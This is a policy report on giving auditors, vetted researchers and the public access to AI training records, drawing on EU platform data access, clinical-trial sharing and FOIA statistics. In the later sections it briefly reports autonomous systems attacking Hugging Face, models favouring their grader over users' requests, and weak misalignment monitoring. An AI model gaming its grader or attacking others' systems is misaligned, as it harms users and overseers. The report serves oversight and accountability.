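Nobody can read all of these records. One person working full time would need around 30 years to read the 3.7 million examples from a single stage of Apertus's post-training, spending a minute on each, and the pretraining data is far larger.

Reading a sample works for common problems but not for rare ones. If 0.1% of a model's attempts contain something worrying, as in Anthropic's logs, someone who reads 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. Anthropic instead used software based on Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts and rate how surprising or concerning each one was. Researchers then read the summaries and went back to the originals where necessary. This was one part of an alignment assessment that took more than 100 hours of expert time in total. A small research group could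 manage that, although it would also have to pay for the AI.

Other researchers are developing AI tools that would suit outside auditors. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI model reads 100 to 200 examples from a dataset of 1,000 and reports any patterns that could lead to misalignment and how common they are. In one dataset of business advice, the model found that 80% to 90% of the answers encouraged people to trust their instincts over the evidence. A sample of that size is large enough to detect such a common pattern, but if only one of the 1,000 examples were harmful, a random sample of 200 would have a one in five chance of including it.

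*Anatomy of Post-Training* examines datasets in which people or AI models chose between pairs of answers. It describes a method that looks inside a language model for concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which revealed undesirable patterns in existing datasets. Someone reading one pair at a time could easily miss a preference that only shows up across thousands of pairs.

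These tools make the size of the records a much smaller obstacle, but they don't remove the problem of invisible side effects. In the study by Ye and colleagues, three AI auditors all failed to pick the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets, even though they were choosing from a list. Larger models were not always better.

The tools also work only if an auditor can run them on the records, and the inspection rules in the copyright cases would make that difficult. An inspector could not send data from Anthropic's offline computer to a commercial AI model, or take away a copy of OpenAI's data to train a small model on it. Approved researchers would face the same obstacles if a developer set the same terms.

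## How access limited to approved researchers has worked

A law could open training records only to people approved in advance, an arrangement known as vetted access. This would keep out most competitors and resellers, and would let researchers see material too sensitive to publish. The European Union has used this approach for large online platforms' internal data since October 2025, but its regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

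### What Article 40 lets researchers ask for

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content, interference in elections and threats to children. The rules for data that anyone can see differ from those for data that only the company holds, such as records of what people saw while scrolling, an example given in *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026).

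| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the company's EU home country |
| Conditions for both | Independence from commercial interests, secure handling of data, a study of systemic risks in the EU | The same |

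Applicants for non-public data must also disclose their funding, explain why they need each kind of data and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, but it only gives an opinion. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually makes the final decision because most of the companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If it approves an application, it requests the data on the researchers' behalf. The company can propose changes or alternatives but can't simply refuse. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, which they can't do at the European Medicines Agency.

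Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that applicants don't have to guess. Klinger and colleagues found that few catalogues contain meaningful information. They cite the pornography site XNXX as a good, if incomplete, example and Meta as a bad one. The European Commission's detailed rules don't require the catalogues to be exhaustive, but researchers may ask for data that a catalogue leaves out. A similar catalogue of training records would help safety researchers write narrower requests.

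The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Approved researchers might therefore be able to request some of OpenAI's internal data, but it is unclear whether that would include training records. An applicant would have to connect those records to a systemic risk in the EU, and OpenAI could argue that the Digital Services Act covers only ChatGPT's search functions.

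### Forty-nine applications

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and common topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The 49 applications amount to about 90 a year for some two dozen services. Academics alone made 137 requests to the European Medicines Agency's open system in 2025. The comparison is rough because an Article 40 application usually covers a whole research project, while a request to the medicines agency can be for a single document.

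A Commission official confirmed in May that no researcher had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had still not approved any applications in September, according to notes on a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). They were examining applications closely and sending researchers several rounds of questions.

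*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one refusal in detail. A team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts, user reports and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's answer on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days.

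The application failed five of the seven criteria, although two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how to run the procedure. The team had not shown enough about its independence, its data security, its need for the data or how it would publish results without exposing personal information. Its members worked full time at universities, but the team failed to prove that they were eligible researchers because the supporting documents were in the wrong language.

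Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before regulators had issued much of their guidance, and they treated the form like a grant proposal instead of a legal application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. That is easier for a large university than for a small nonprofit, where many AI safety researchers work.

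Funding is another obstacle because applicants have to document it, but funders often want to know that a project will get its data before they pay for it. A law on training records could avoid this problem by letting regulators approve projects on the condition that they later secure funding.

### X and the rule for public data

The rule for public data, under which companies choose who gets access, has a longer record. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. Marsh and Seiling (2026) reviewed the decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* after US lawmakers released it. For the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on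 applications part-time.

X often asked applicants for more information about one point and then rejected them on another. It also rejected researchers because they lived outside the EU, which isn't a legal ground for refusal. Yet it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it could hardly argue that the data was too sensitive for academics. AI developers would have a stronger argument for secrecy, because they don't sell their training logs.

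Other companies accept more applications. TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rose from 33% to 61%, according to the companies' own disclosures, collected by Klinger and colleagues. It isn't clear why the rates rose, and applicants may simply have learned what to write. Researchers who reported their own experiences waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X, 32 from TikTok and 13 from YouTube, but the YouTube figure is based on three applications.

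In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to make access free, speed up its decisions and let eligible researchers collect public posts with their own software. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. Nearly three years after the rule took effect, X still did not fully comply.

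### What researchers receive after approval

Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe testing Meta's and TikTok's research tools. They set up controlled accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts, and then looked for the same posts in the research tools.

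Instagram's tool leaves out accounts with few followers, which alone excluded 49% of the posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser. Most of the missing fields showed how TikTok had treated a post, such as whether it had labelled the post or reduced its reach.

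Access to AI training records could have the same problem, and it could be harder to detect. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure what was missing because they had collected the posts independently. Nobody outside an AI company can watch a training run, so an approved researcher who received half of the logs might never know that the other half existed. The omissions could also follow the same pattern, with plenty of data about what users wrote and little about what the developer decided to reward.

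### Platforms for clinical trial data

Drug companies have used vetted access for longer. In 2013 the American and European industry associations committed their members to sharing clinical trial data about individual patients with qualified researchers who asked for it, after removing names and other identifying details. Researchers can apply through platforms such as ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, or directly to some companies. *EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing* (Sudlow, Branson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the arrangements at all the major companies. Most of its authors worked in the industry, so it is better evidence of what companies expect than of how applicants fare.

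A researcher who wants a company's clinical trial data has to name the trials, explain the scientific aim and usually submit a full plan for the statistical analysis. The proposal also lists the team, its funding and any conflicts of interest. The reviewers may be the company's own staff, outsiders it has chosen or outsiders chosen by a third party, depending on the company. After approval, the researcher signs a legally binding agreement, and the company removes identifying details before sharing the data.

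Sudlow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the benefits of sharing patient data had "yet to be fully realised", and their guide suggests several reasons. Many companies shared data only for drugs approved in both the United States and the EU, and some made researchers wait until 18 months after the trial report or until a journal had published the results. Files from old trials could be on archived servers, and their analysis code might no longer run easily. Researchers also had trouble finding the right trial, because journal articles rarely included the company's internal study number.

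Some data goes unused for less worrying reasons. Sudlow and colleagues advise researchers to check first whether the trial report already answers their question, since the report may be quicker to get than the data. There may also be many trials that no one wants to re-examine. The share of datasets that researchers request is therefore a poor measure of whether a platform works.

The requirement for an analysis plan would matter more for AI. It suits a narrow question, such as whether a developer trained a model on a particular safety test. It could also suit researchers who have noticed an odd behaviour and want to trace it, as Murray and colleagues did with open data. It would not suit someone looking for aims in a model that nobody has noticed yet, because they can't say in advance which logs will matter, and a reviewer might reasonably reject their proposal as too vague.

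Some drug companies have a contractor analyse the data for the researcher, who never handles it. An AI developer or a contractor could likewise run an auditor's software on training records, or train a small model on them, without letting a copy leave the building. This would avoid one of the main limits of the inspection rooms in the copyright cases, but the auditor would have to trust whoever ran the software.

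### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some AI companies already give selected outsiders confidential information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. No law required Anthropic to share confidential material, but it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

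In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

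METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested because it had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. Even a careful reader of the public version alone would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Readers of the review learn which conclusion the hidden evidence supported, but they can't examine the examples or judge whether METR weighed them correctly. They also can't tell what Anthropic chose not to show METR. Still, the review is much more informative than an assurance from Anthropic would have been, because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation and so had little reason to exaggerate the company's weakness.

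METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly remedies the problem of secrecy. It states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they know whether the published evidence is meant to be enough to support the conclusions. A law could require approved inspectors of training records to make the same kind of statement.

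### The case against approval, and the replies

The European scheme's main weakness so far is that it has gone eleven months without approving a researcher. The Tamiflu case showed that a few careful researchers can be enough, but this scheme has yet to approve any. Klinger and colleagues respond that the law is new and will work only if people use it, because regulators need strong applications to win the legal disputes ahead. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that weak applications lengthen the queue for everyone. Eleven months is too short a period to condemn the scheme, but it does show that a legal right can take a long time to yield any data.

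Critics also object to the limits on who gets access. AlgorithmWatch's *Platforms oppressing public interest research* reports that in 2021 a member of the European Parliament asked what the draft law would do for journalists and civil society groups, since it offered access only to academics. The final law lets people without an academic post use public data but still reserves non-public data for research organisations. Under a similar rule for training records, The Atlantic could not have applied for the data behind its Books3 search tool. An approved academic could not have given the magazine the data either, because the contracts limit it to the research team.

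The ban on commercial interests would exclude rival developers, as intended, but it could also exclude many of the people best able to read the records. The team that traced odd behaviour to Tülu 3's training data included employees of two AI companies. A strict ban would bar them, but loosening it would let a competitor gain access through a research partnership. Regulators would have to decide such cases, and CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* criticises the European rules for leaving them a lot of discretion over who counts as a researcher.

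Supporters of vetting argue that access was worse without it. Klinger and colleagues recall that researchers used to need a contact inside the company or the money to buy platform data from brokers, and that academics often stored the data carelessly. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their refusal, defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. The same argument applies to post-training records that contain users' conversations, but it is much weaker for reward rules, which contain no personal data.

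The European Medicines Agency releases company trial reports to people who don't have to prove that they are researchers. Sensitive company documents can therefore be opened without vetting, at least where a regulator already holds them. Klinger and colleagues understate what the agency has done when they say that no major industry, including the drug industry, has previously had a legal duty to share data with independent researchers.

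Researchers' dependence on the company is harder to remove. Under Article 40, a regulator acts as an intermediary between the researcher and the platform, and the Commission can fine a company that obstructs access. METR has no such backing. It still published severe criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that invited reviewers are not always lenient, but Anthropic could decide not to invite it again.

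## A forecast of who would ask for AI training records

Europe lets only researchers apply for online platforms' internal data, but a right open to anyone would attract a much wider range of people. Existing disclosure systems give some idea of who they would be, though several of these systems have never had a count of their users.

| System | Records | How people get them | Largest known user group | Researchers and journalists | What the public gained |
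|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA at 60 US agencies | Mostly personal files | Request | First-person requesters, 67% | Journalists 2%, researchers not counted | Some news and research, but mostly private benefits |
| Eight US agencies that deal with companies | Inspections, bids, filings | Request | Commercial requesters, 57% to 96% | Usually a small share | Not measured |
| Canada without the immigration department | Government records | Request | Members of the public, 36% | Journalists 16.5%, academics 5% | News stories, not counted |
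| European Medicines Agency, 2025 | Drug trial reports and related documents | Request | Commercial requesters, 67% | Academics 19%, journalists 1.5% | Independent drug reviews, as with Tamiflu |
| EDGAR | Company filings | Free publication | Automated programs, mostly with unknown owners | Hard to identify | Free information on listed companies |
| Californian and EU summaries | Short descriptions of training data | Free publication | No count | A few known readers | Little about how any model behaves |
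| Copyright lawsuits | Training data, internal messages | Court-ordered inspection | Owners' lawyers and experts | None in their own right | Rulings that revealed Anthropic's use of pirate libraries |
| *Bartz* book list | Books Anthropic downloaded | Online search | Authors and publishers | Not counted | Payments to owners |
| Open datasets | Complete training data | Download | No count | Led the best-known investigations | Discovery of pirated books, abuse images and causes of odd behaviour |
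| Article 40 | Platforms' internal data | Approval | Nobody approved by September 2026 | Only researchers can apply | Nothing yet |

As the Tamiflu case showed, the size of a group is a poor guide to how much the public benefits from it. Kwoka concluded that first-person FOIA requests can be vital to the people who make them but largely don't help the public learn what its government is doing. By contrast, when Ferran and Nevitt contacted researchers who had used trial reports in published studies, everyone who replied said the work would have been impossible without the reports.

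### Ten thousand requests under three mixes

Suppose people made 10,000 requests a year for AI developers' training records, somewhat fewer than the SEC receives under FOIA. The table applies three known mixes of requesters to that total, using figures from Kwoka (2022), the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, and Ferran and Nevitt.

| Requester | 60 US agencies, fiscal 2016 | Canada without immigration, 2024–25 | European Medicines Agency, 2016 |
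|---|---|---|---|
| People asking about themselves | 6,700 | Mostly use a separate law | No category |
| Businesses and other commercial requesters | 800 | 1,880 | 7,600 |
| Journalists | 200 | 1,650 | Fewer than 540 |
| Academics | Not counted | 530 | Part of 1,860 non-commercial requests |
| Members of the public and organisations | Not counted | 3,890 | Part of the same 1,860 |
| Unidentified | 2,300 | 2,040 | Fewer than 540 |

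The American mix is the best match for membership queries and for requests about a user's own conversations, although a novelist has much less at stake than an immigrant.

The mix of people who request records from the medicines agency is a suitable guide to who would request lists of sources, filtering rules and reward code, because these are also technical documents about a company's product. It probably overstates the share of requests that would come from rivals, since there are far fewer AI developers than drug companies. The mix may also be out of date. Using the agency's 2025 figures instead would give a forecast of 6,650 commercial requests, 1,870 from academics and 150 from journalists.

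Incident notes and records of failed training runs are closer to the records Canadian ministries hold, because they show how an organisation made decisions and what went wrong. Journalists would make a larger share of the requests for these records than for any other kind. If a law opened every kind of record, the overall mix of requesters would be an average of the mixes for the three kinds, weighted by how many people wanted each.

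### Why creators could outnumber everyone else

People increasingly ask governments for records about themselves. Outside the immigration department, Canadian institutions received 33,727 access requests in 2015–16 and 33,928 in 2024–25, though the number rose temporarily in between. Over the same period, requests for personal information grew from 55,541 to 134,528, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Canada extended the right to request personal information to people everywhere in 2022, but foreigners abroad made only 15,728 of the requests in 2024–25.

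Many people also want an answer more than a document. The European Medicines Agency received 6,636 requests for information in 2025, about nine times as many as its 732 requests for documents. The agency doesn't say who sent them. Someone who wonders whether a model was trained on their book wants the same kind of short answer.

The *Bartz* settlement allows a rough estimate of this demand. If only 1% of the 506,194 potential owners the administrator reached directly asked an AI developer one question a year, with no payment on offer, they would make about 5,060 requests annually. This estimate leaves out photographers, musicians, programmers and everyone whose posts or conversations ended up in a dataset. It also counts only one request per person, though some people would ask several developers.

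The 1% is a deliberately low guess, but a slow procedure with a long form could make the true figure even lower.

### How many safety researchers could ask

The number of safety researchers limits how many requests they can make. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. If the technical workforce kept growing at its long-run rate of 21% a year, it would reach about 730 in 2026.

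The author made an intuitive guess at each organisation's staff, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count. The author replied that the newer estimates covered more organisations and assumed, for simplicity, that each had always been its present size. That explains some of the rise, but the count also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time. Doubling the count would give about 1,460 technical researchers.

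About 90 of the 600 people work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. They may already have access to some of their own company's records, and they would look like competitors if they asked for another company's.

Drug research gives some idea of how many of the rest would use the right. *The use of clinical study reports* (Hodkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20 of the 160 people who answered the 2016 survey of medical reviewers had requested or used regulatory documents, making 47 requests between them. If the 730 safety researchers used the right at the same rate, about 90 of them would make roughly 210 requests in total.

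That could be too high, because the 47 requests were made over more than one year and the sample was self-selected. People who approve of disclosure also don't necessarily use it. Of the 133 reviewers who had never considered regulatory documents, 109 thought that reviews should use them in at least some cases. But the estimate could also be too low, because AI safety researchers have few other ways to see a commercial model's training records, and they might ask several developers the same question.

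If 5% of the 730 safety researchers asked once each, they would make about 37 requests. If the field were twice as large and half of it made three requests each, the total would be about 2,200. Applying the medicines agency's 2025 mix of requesters gives 1,870 academic requests. Safety researchers could make that many only if all 730 averaged more than two a year, so most academic requests would probably come from other fields, such as law, linguistics and social science.

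### The forecast

This forecast assumes a law that opens every kind of training record through one written procedure, at little cost to the requester, with trade secret protection similar to FOIA's. It covers the law's second full year, after any initial rush. Requests are sorted by purpose, so a lawyer preparing a novelist's lawsuit counts as a litigant, and a publisher checking for its catalogue counts as a business. The confidence is the chance that the true number would fall within the range.

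| Group | Best estimate per 10,000 requests | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person requesters | 5,000 | 3,000 to 8,000 | 65% |
| Competitors and other businesses | 2,400 | 1,000 to 4,500 | 70% |
| Litigants and their lawyers | 1,200 | 400 to 2,500 | 60% |
| Journalists | 500 | 200 to 1,200 | 75% |
| Safety researchers | 200 | 50 to 500 | 80% |
| Others, including other academics | 700 | No forecast | |

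People asking about their own material have about a 75% chance of being the largest group of requesters. Nearly all of them would want to know whether a developer had used a particular work or account. Individually, they would publish little beyond posts about the answers they got, but an authors' organisation could collect thousands of answers and show which publishers or genres a developer had relied on.

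Most of the business requests would come from resellers, licensing organisations and companies checking a model's legal risks. They would ask for source lists and licence terms, often in bulk. Rival developers might make 300 of the 2,400 requests under their own names, and would want data mixes and reward rules. These groups would publish almost nothing, although resellers would sell what they collected.

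The estimated share of requests from litigants falls between 9%, which was law firms' share of requests to the European Medicines Agency in 2025, and 20%, their share at the US Federal Trade Commission. Litigants would look for sources, collection dates and evidence of copying, and the public would see what they found mainly in court filings.

Journalists would ask about failures, dangerous data and decisions that executives would rather not discuss. Perhaps one request in five would lead to a story, but there is no good data on this. Some outlets would be hard to classify because they are also suing AI companies. The New York Times, for example, is suing OpenAI, and Columbia Journalism Review lists it among the five traditional news organisations that made the most FOIA requests in FOIA Mapper's data.

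Safety researchers would mostly want reward rules, logs and incident notes, and would probably publish more per request than any other group except journalists. In the survey by Hodkinson and colleagues, 16 of the 20 people who had sought regulatory documents obtained data and used it in a review. That is about one review for every three requests, so 200 requests at the same rate would lead to nearly 70 publications. AI developers would withhold more than drug regulators do, so a more realistic forecast is 15 to 60 papers or detailed posts, with 60% confidence.

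### How the shares move

The shares depend mostly on how many creators ask. The next table keeps the other groups' requests at 5,000 in total and changes only the proportion of the 506,194 book owners who ask.

| Owners who ask | Total requests | First-person | Businesses | Journalists | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,506 | 9% | 44% | 9% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 10,062 | 50% | 24% | 5% | 2.0% |
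| 5% | 30,310 | 84% | 8% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 24%, as in *Bartz* | 126,487 | 96% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Creators would overtake businesses once about 0.5% of the owners asked. Safety researchers make 200 requests in every row, so their share falls only because other groups make more. If creators used a separate lookup page instead, businesses would make 48% of the remaining 5,000 requests, journalists 10% and safety researchers 4%.

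### Press interest and AI agents

AI attracts far more coverage than mine inspections or military bids, so journalists may ask for records more often than American averages suggest. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, where the news media made 30% of requests, could be a better guide. Even if journalists made four times as many requests as the forecast assumes, their share would rise only to 17%, behind first-person requesters at 43% and businesses at 21%.

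Journalists' time also limits how much they can ask for, and requests from Canadian media have held steady in recent years, according to Beeby. A popular story about training data might lead many more creators than reporters to start asking for records.

The objection about AI agents is stronger, because the estimate for safety researchers is based on people writing the requests and reading the records themselves. An agent could draft a hundred precise requests for one researcher and search the replies overnight. If agents multiplied safety researchers' requests by ten and nothing else changed, the researchers' share of all requests would rise from 2% to 17%.

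Resellers would have the same agents and more money to run them. If business requests also grew tenfold, businesses would make 72% of all requests and safety researchers 6%. This possibility accounts for much of the 30% chance that businesses fall outside their forecast range. A creator with one book has only one question, so agents would increase first-person requests mainly by leading more people to make one.

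Answering requests would still be expensive with AI agents, at least while people have to check what a developer can release. The average cost of processing a Canadian access request rose from C$514 to C$605 in 2024–25. Outside the immigration department, the number of pages processed grew by a third even though requests fell. The Information Commissioner's office links this growth to databases, spreadsheets and Teams messages. Training logs would be longer than any of these records.

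If reading records took little effort, safety researchers could benefit without filing more requests, because their agents could search records that someone else had already obtained. Canadian institutions received 59,839 informal requests in 2024–25, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and these include requests for copies of earlier releases. Institutions other than the immigration department received about 47,000 of these, compared with 33,928 formal requests. A count of formal requests for training records could similarly miss most of the people who read the records.

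### What would prove the forecast wrong

Given the stated confidences, one or two of the five ranges should turn out wrong even if the forecast is sound. Three or more misses would mean that it was overconfident. Some results would also undermine the reasoning behind it:

- Creators can ask about their own works through the same procedure as everyone else, but make fewer than 1,000 of 10,000 requests. Curiosity without payment would then be much weaker than the 1% assumption implies.
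- Journalists make more requests than businesses do for two years running.
- Safety researchers make more than 1,000 of 10,000 requests without heavy use of AI agents, which would mean that the drug reviewers were a bad comparison.
- Source lists and incident notes attract the same mix of requesters. The forecast depends on the type of record determining who asks.

Some evidence could arrive before any country creates a general right. If Congress passed the TRAIN Act, federal courts could count who obtained subpoenas under it. If the estimate of 5,000 is roughly right, many individual creators should be among them, although the required sworn statement would deter some. If licensing organisations obtained nearly all the subpoenas, the estimate would probably be far too high.

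## Which rules would steer the right towards safety questions

Under the open right in the forecast, safety researchers would make about 200 of every 10,000 requests. No rule is likely to put them in the majority, because authors far outnumber them. But rules could shorten the wait for those 200 requests and make the answers more useful. Other disclosure systems have already tried most of the options.

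### Open the records that explain behaviour

The most important choice is which records the law covers. Lists of data sources are mainly useful to people with copyright and privacy questions, so a law meant to help with alignment would also have to require developers to keep post-training data, reward rules, training logs and incident notes, and to open them to inspection.

In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since it tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers and wants to do more of this work inside AI companies. But its joint research with OpenAI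 also supports that conclusion. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader preferred over what users had asked for. Only records from several points in training would show such a trend.

Developers could reply that engineers write frank incident notes because no outsider will read them. If the notes became public, engineers might write fewer or choose milder words, as listed companies did once they knew software was scanning their filings. A law could reduce this problem by specifying the facts each note must contain, such as the date, the training run, what the model did and what the team changed.

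It could also delay publication. SEC officials once proposed posting companies' confidential exhibits on EDGAR automatically when each confidentiality order expired. Their successors saw no obvious barrier except a lack of resources, according to *Inside FOIA, Inc*. Incident notes could be published the same way, although the SEC's typical ten-year wait would be far too long for an AI model.

### Take routine questions out of the queue

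Kwoka argues that agencies should respond to the large number of business requests by publishing all records of the kinds people routinely ask for, and that restricting those requests wouldn't solve the problem. FOIA already has a weaker version of this rule, which requires agencies to post a record once people have requested it three times. That misses most commercial demand, because a company that files a thousand requests for bid summaries wants a different bid each time.

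The best example is the Environmental Protection Agency's MyProperty website, which lets anyone enter an address and print a report that the agency promised would be identical to the answer to a FOIA request. In September 2016 the agency added certificates that consultants needed for property deals. In *Inside FOIA, Inc*, published two months later, Kwoka predicted that the website would free staff to help other requesters, but it was too early to measure the savings.

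The approach works less well when someone has to check each record. The FDA issues between 10,000 and 12,000 inspection forms a year, and people request only 25% to 35% of them. In the year Kwoka studied, the agency released 93% of the requested forms in full, but staff still had to read every one to find the exceptions. Publishing every form would mean reviewing about three to four times as many.

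Lists of data sources, licence terms and collection dates resemble the property records, because many people want them and a developer could prepare them in a standard form. Reward code is more like the inspection forms, except that developers would want to withhold far more of it. A law could therefore require developers to publish the lists and let people request the code individually. Rivals would read the published lists too, but they could otherwise have bought them from a reseller. Small research groups would get the lists free, on the same day as rivals.

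A membership query would do the same for people asking about their own works. Barry Walters of the SEC agreed that in theory a search page like MyProperty could tell a company whether the SEC held investigation files on a business and, if it did, direct the company to file a request. Kwoka estimated that this would remove thousands of requests from the queue. Most novelists would also be satisfied with a yes or no on whether their books are in the training data.

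The table applies both measures to the forecast. It assumes a lookup page answers 80% of first-person requests and published lists answer 80% of business requests, other than the 300 from rival developers. The 80% figure is illustrative, taken from the share of EPA requests that used to concern a particular address.

| | Forecast | With a lookup page | With a lookup page and published lists |
|---|---|---|---|
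| First-person requesters | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Competitors and other businesses | 2,400 | 2,400 | 720 |
| Litigants and their lawyers | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Journalists | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Safety researchers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Others | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,320 |
| Safety researchers' share | 2.0% | 3.3% | 4.6% |

The queue would shrink by 57%, but the workload would fall by less because the requests that disappeared would be the easy ones. Safety researchers would still make fewer than one request in 20.

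A developer that expects a lawsuit after every "yes" has a reason to build a lookup that finds very little. A regulator could check for this by submitting passages sampled from the training data, along with paraphrases of them, and publishing the share that the lookup found. The law would also have to allow bulk queries, which researchers would need to check safety tests.

An index of the records each developer holds would help safety researchers and journalists most. Resellers, who ask for the same documents every month, already know what those documents are called, but a newcomer has to guess. The index could list each major training run with its dates, the versions of its reward rules, its logs and incident notes, and anything the developer has since deleted. Developers might complain that even the number of runs is a secret, or fill the index with vague entries, as Meta did with its catalogue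 under the Digital Services Act. Standard headings and neutral reference numbers would deal with much of this, and a regulator could check a few entries against the files.

### Charge and sort people by purpose

Some reformers still want to make businesses pay. In *A modest proposal for fee reform*, Blutstein (2022) proposes that Congress make commercial requesters cover nearly the full cost of their requests. When Congress created the current fee categories in 1986, Senator Orrin Hatch predicted that they could recover up to $60 million from commercial requesters, but in fiscal 2020 agencies collected $2.1 million from all requesters. Blutstein, who runs FOIA operations for a Republican research firm, also suggests giving agencies longer to answer commercial requests. Illinois already allows 21 business days for commercial requests and five for others.

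Blutstein concedes that businesses could avoid the fees by having someone else file for them, but thinks Congress should try anyway. That is reasonable if the aim is to save taxpayers money, since collecting half the fees is better than collecting almost none, but it is less convincing as a way to put safety questions first. The large companies that the rule is supposed to slow down are also the requesters most able to hire a stand-in.

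A promise to publish might be a better test than a label. The law could offer low fees and a faster queue to anyone who agreed to post the records they received within, say, six months. This would deter resellers and rivals that want information nobody else has. Most researchers would publish anyway, and journalists would have time to finish a story before posting the records. Some companies would still accept the terms for the lower fees, but the records they obtained would become public.

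### Require a proper purpose

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records only if they have a "proper purpose". Section 220 of its corporation law defines this as a purpose reasonably related to their interest as shareholders. Investigating suspected mismanagement can qualify.

The test has not kept litigants out. Judges were often sceptical of shareholders who sued without inspecting the records first, and were more likely to dismiss their complaints, according to Mondaq's *Delaware significantly narrows scope of stockholder inspection of corporate books and records*. Finkel and Blander (2025), in *Recent Amendments to Delaware’s “Books and Records” Statute*, describe Section 220 as a critical tool for public investors, such as pension funds, that want to investigate mismanagement, judge whether a lawsuit would succeed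 or monitor a board. Both sources are lawyers' accounts with no counts of users, so we can't tell from them how many inspections end in a lawsuit.

Shareholders also asked for more and more records. Delaware's law let them inspect the stock ledger, the list of shareholders and "other books and records". *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains that people originally expected the last phrase to cover core documents such as board minutes, but some courts ordered inspections almost as broad as discovery in a lawsuit.

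In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced the open-ended phrase "books and records" with a definition. Mayer Brown (2025) concludes that the amendments significantly narrow what a shareholder can normally inspect. They apply to demands made after February 17, the day legislators introduced them. Shareholders who want anything outside the defined categories now need stronger evidence. A Delaware court first applied the new rules in December 2025, in *Moran v. Unation*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21's amended books and records* advises shareholders to state their purposes clearly. However, Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026) describes a later 3–2 decision as a sign of flexibility.

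A right to inspect training records could follow the same course. If its wording were vague, litigants would test how far it went, companies would complain about the burden, and legislators might cut it back to formal documents. It would then probably still cover board papers and published safety reports, but not logs and incident notes. Naming the records in the law from the start would make this less likely.

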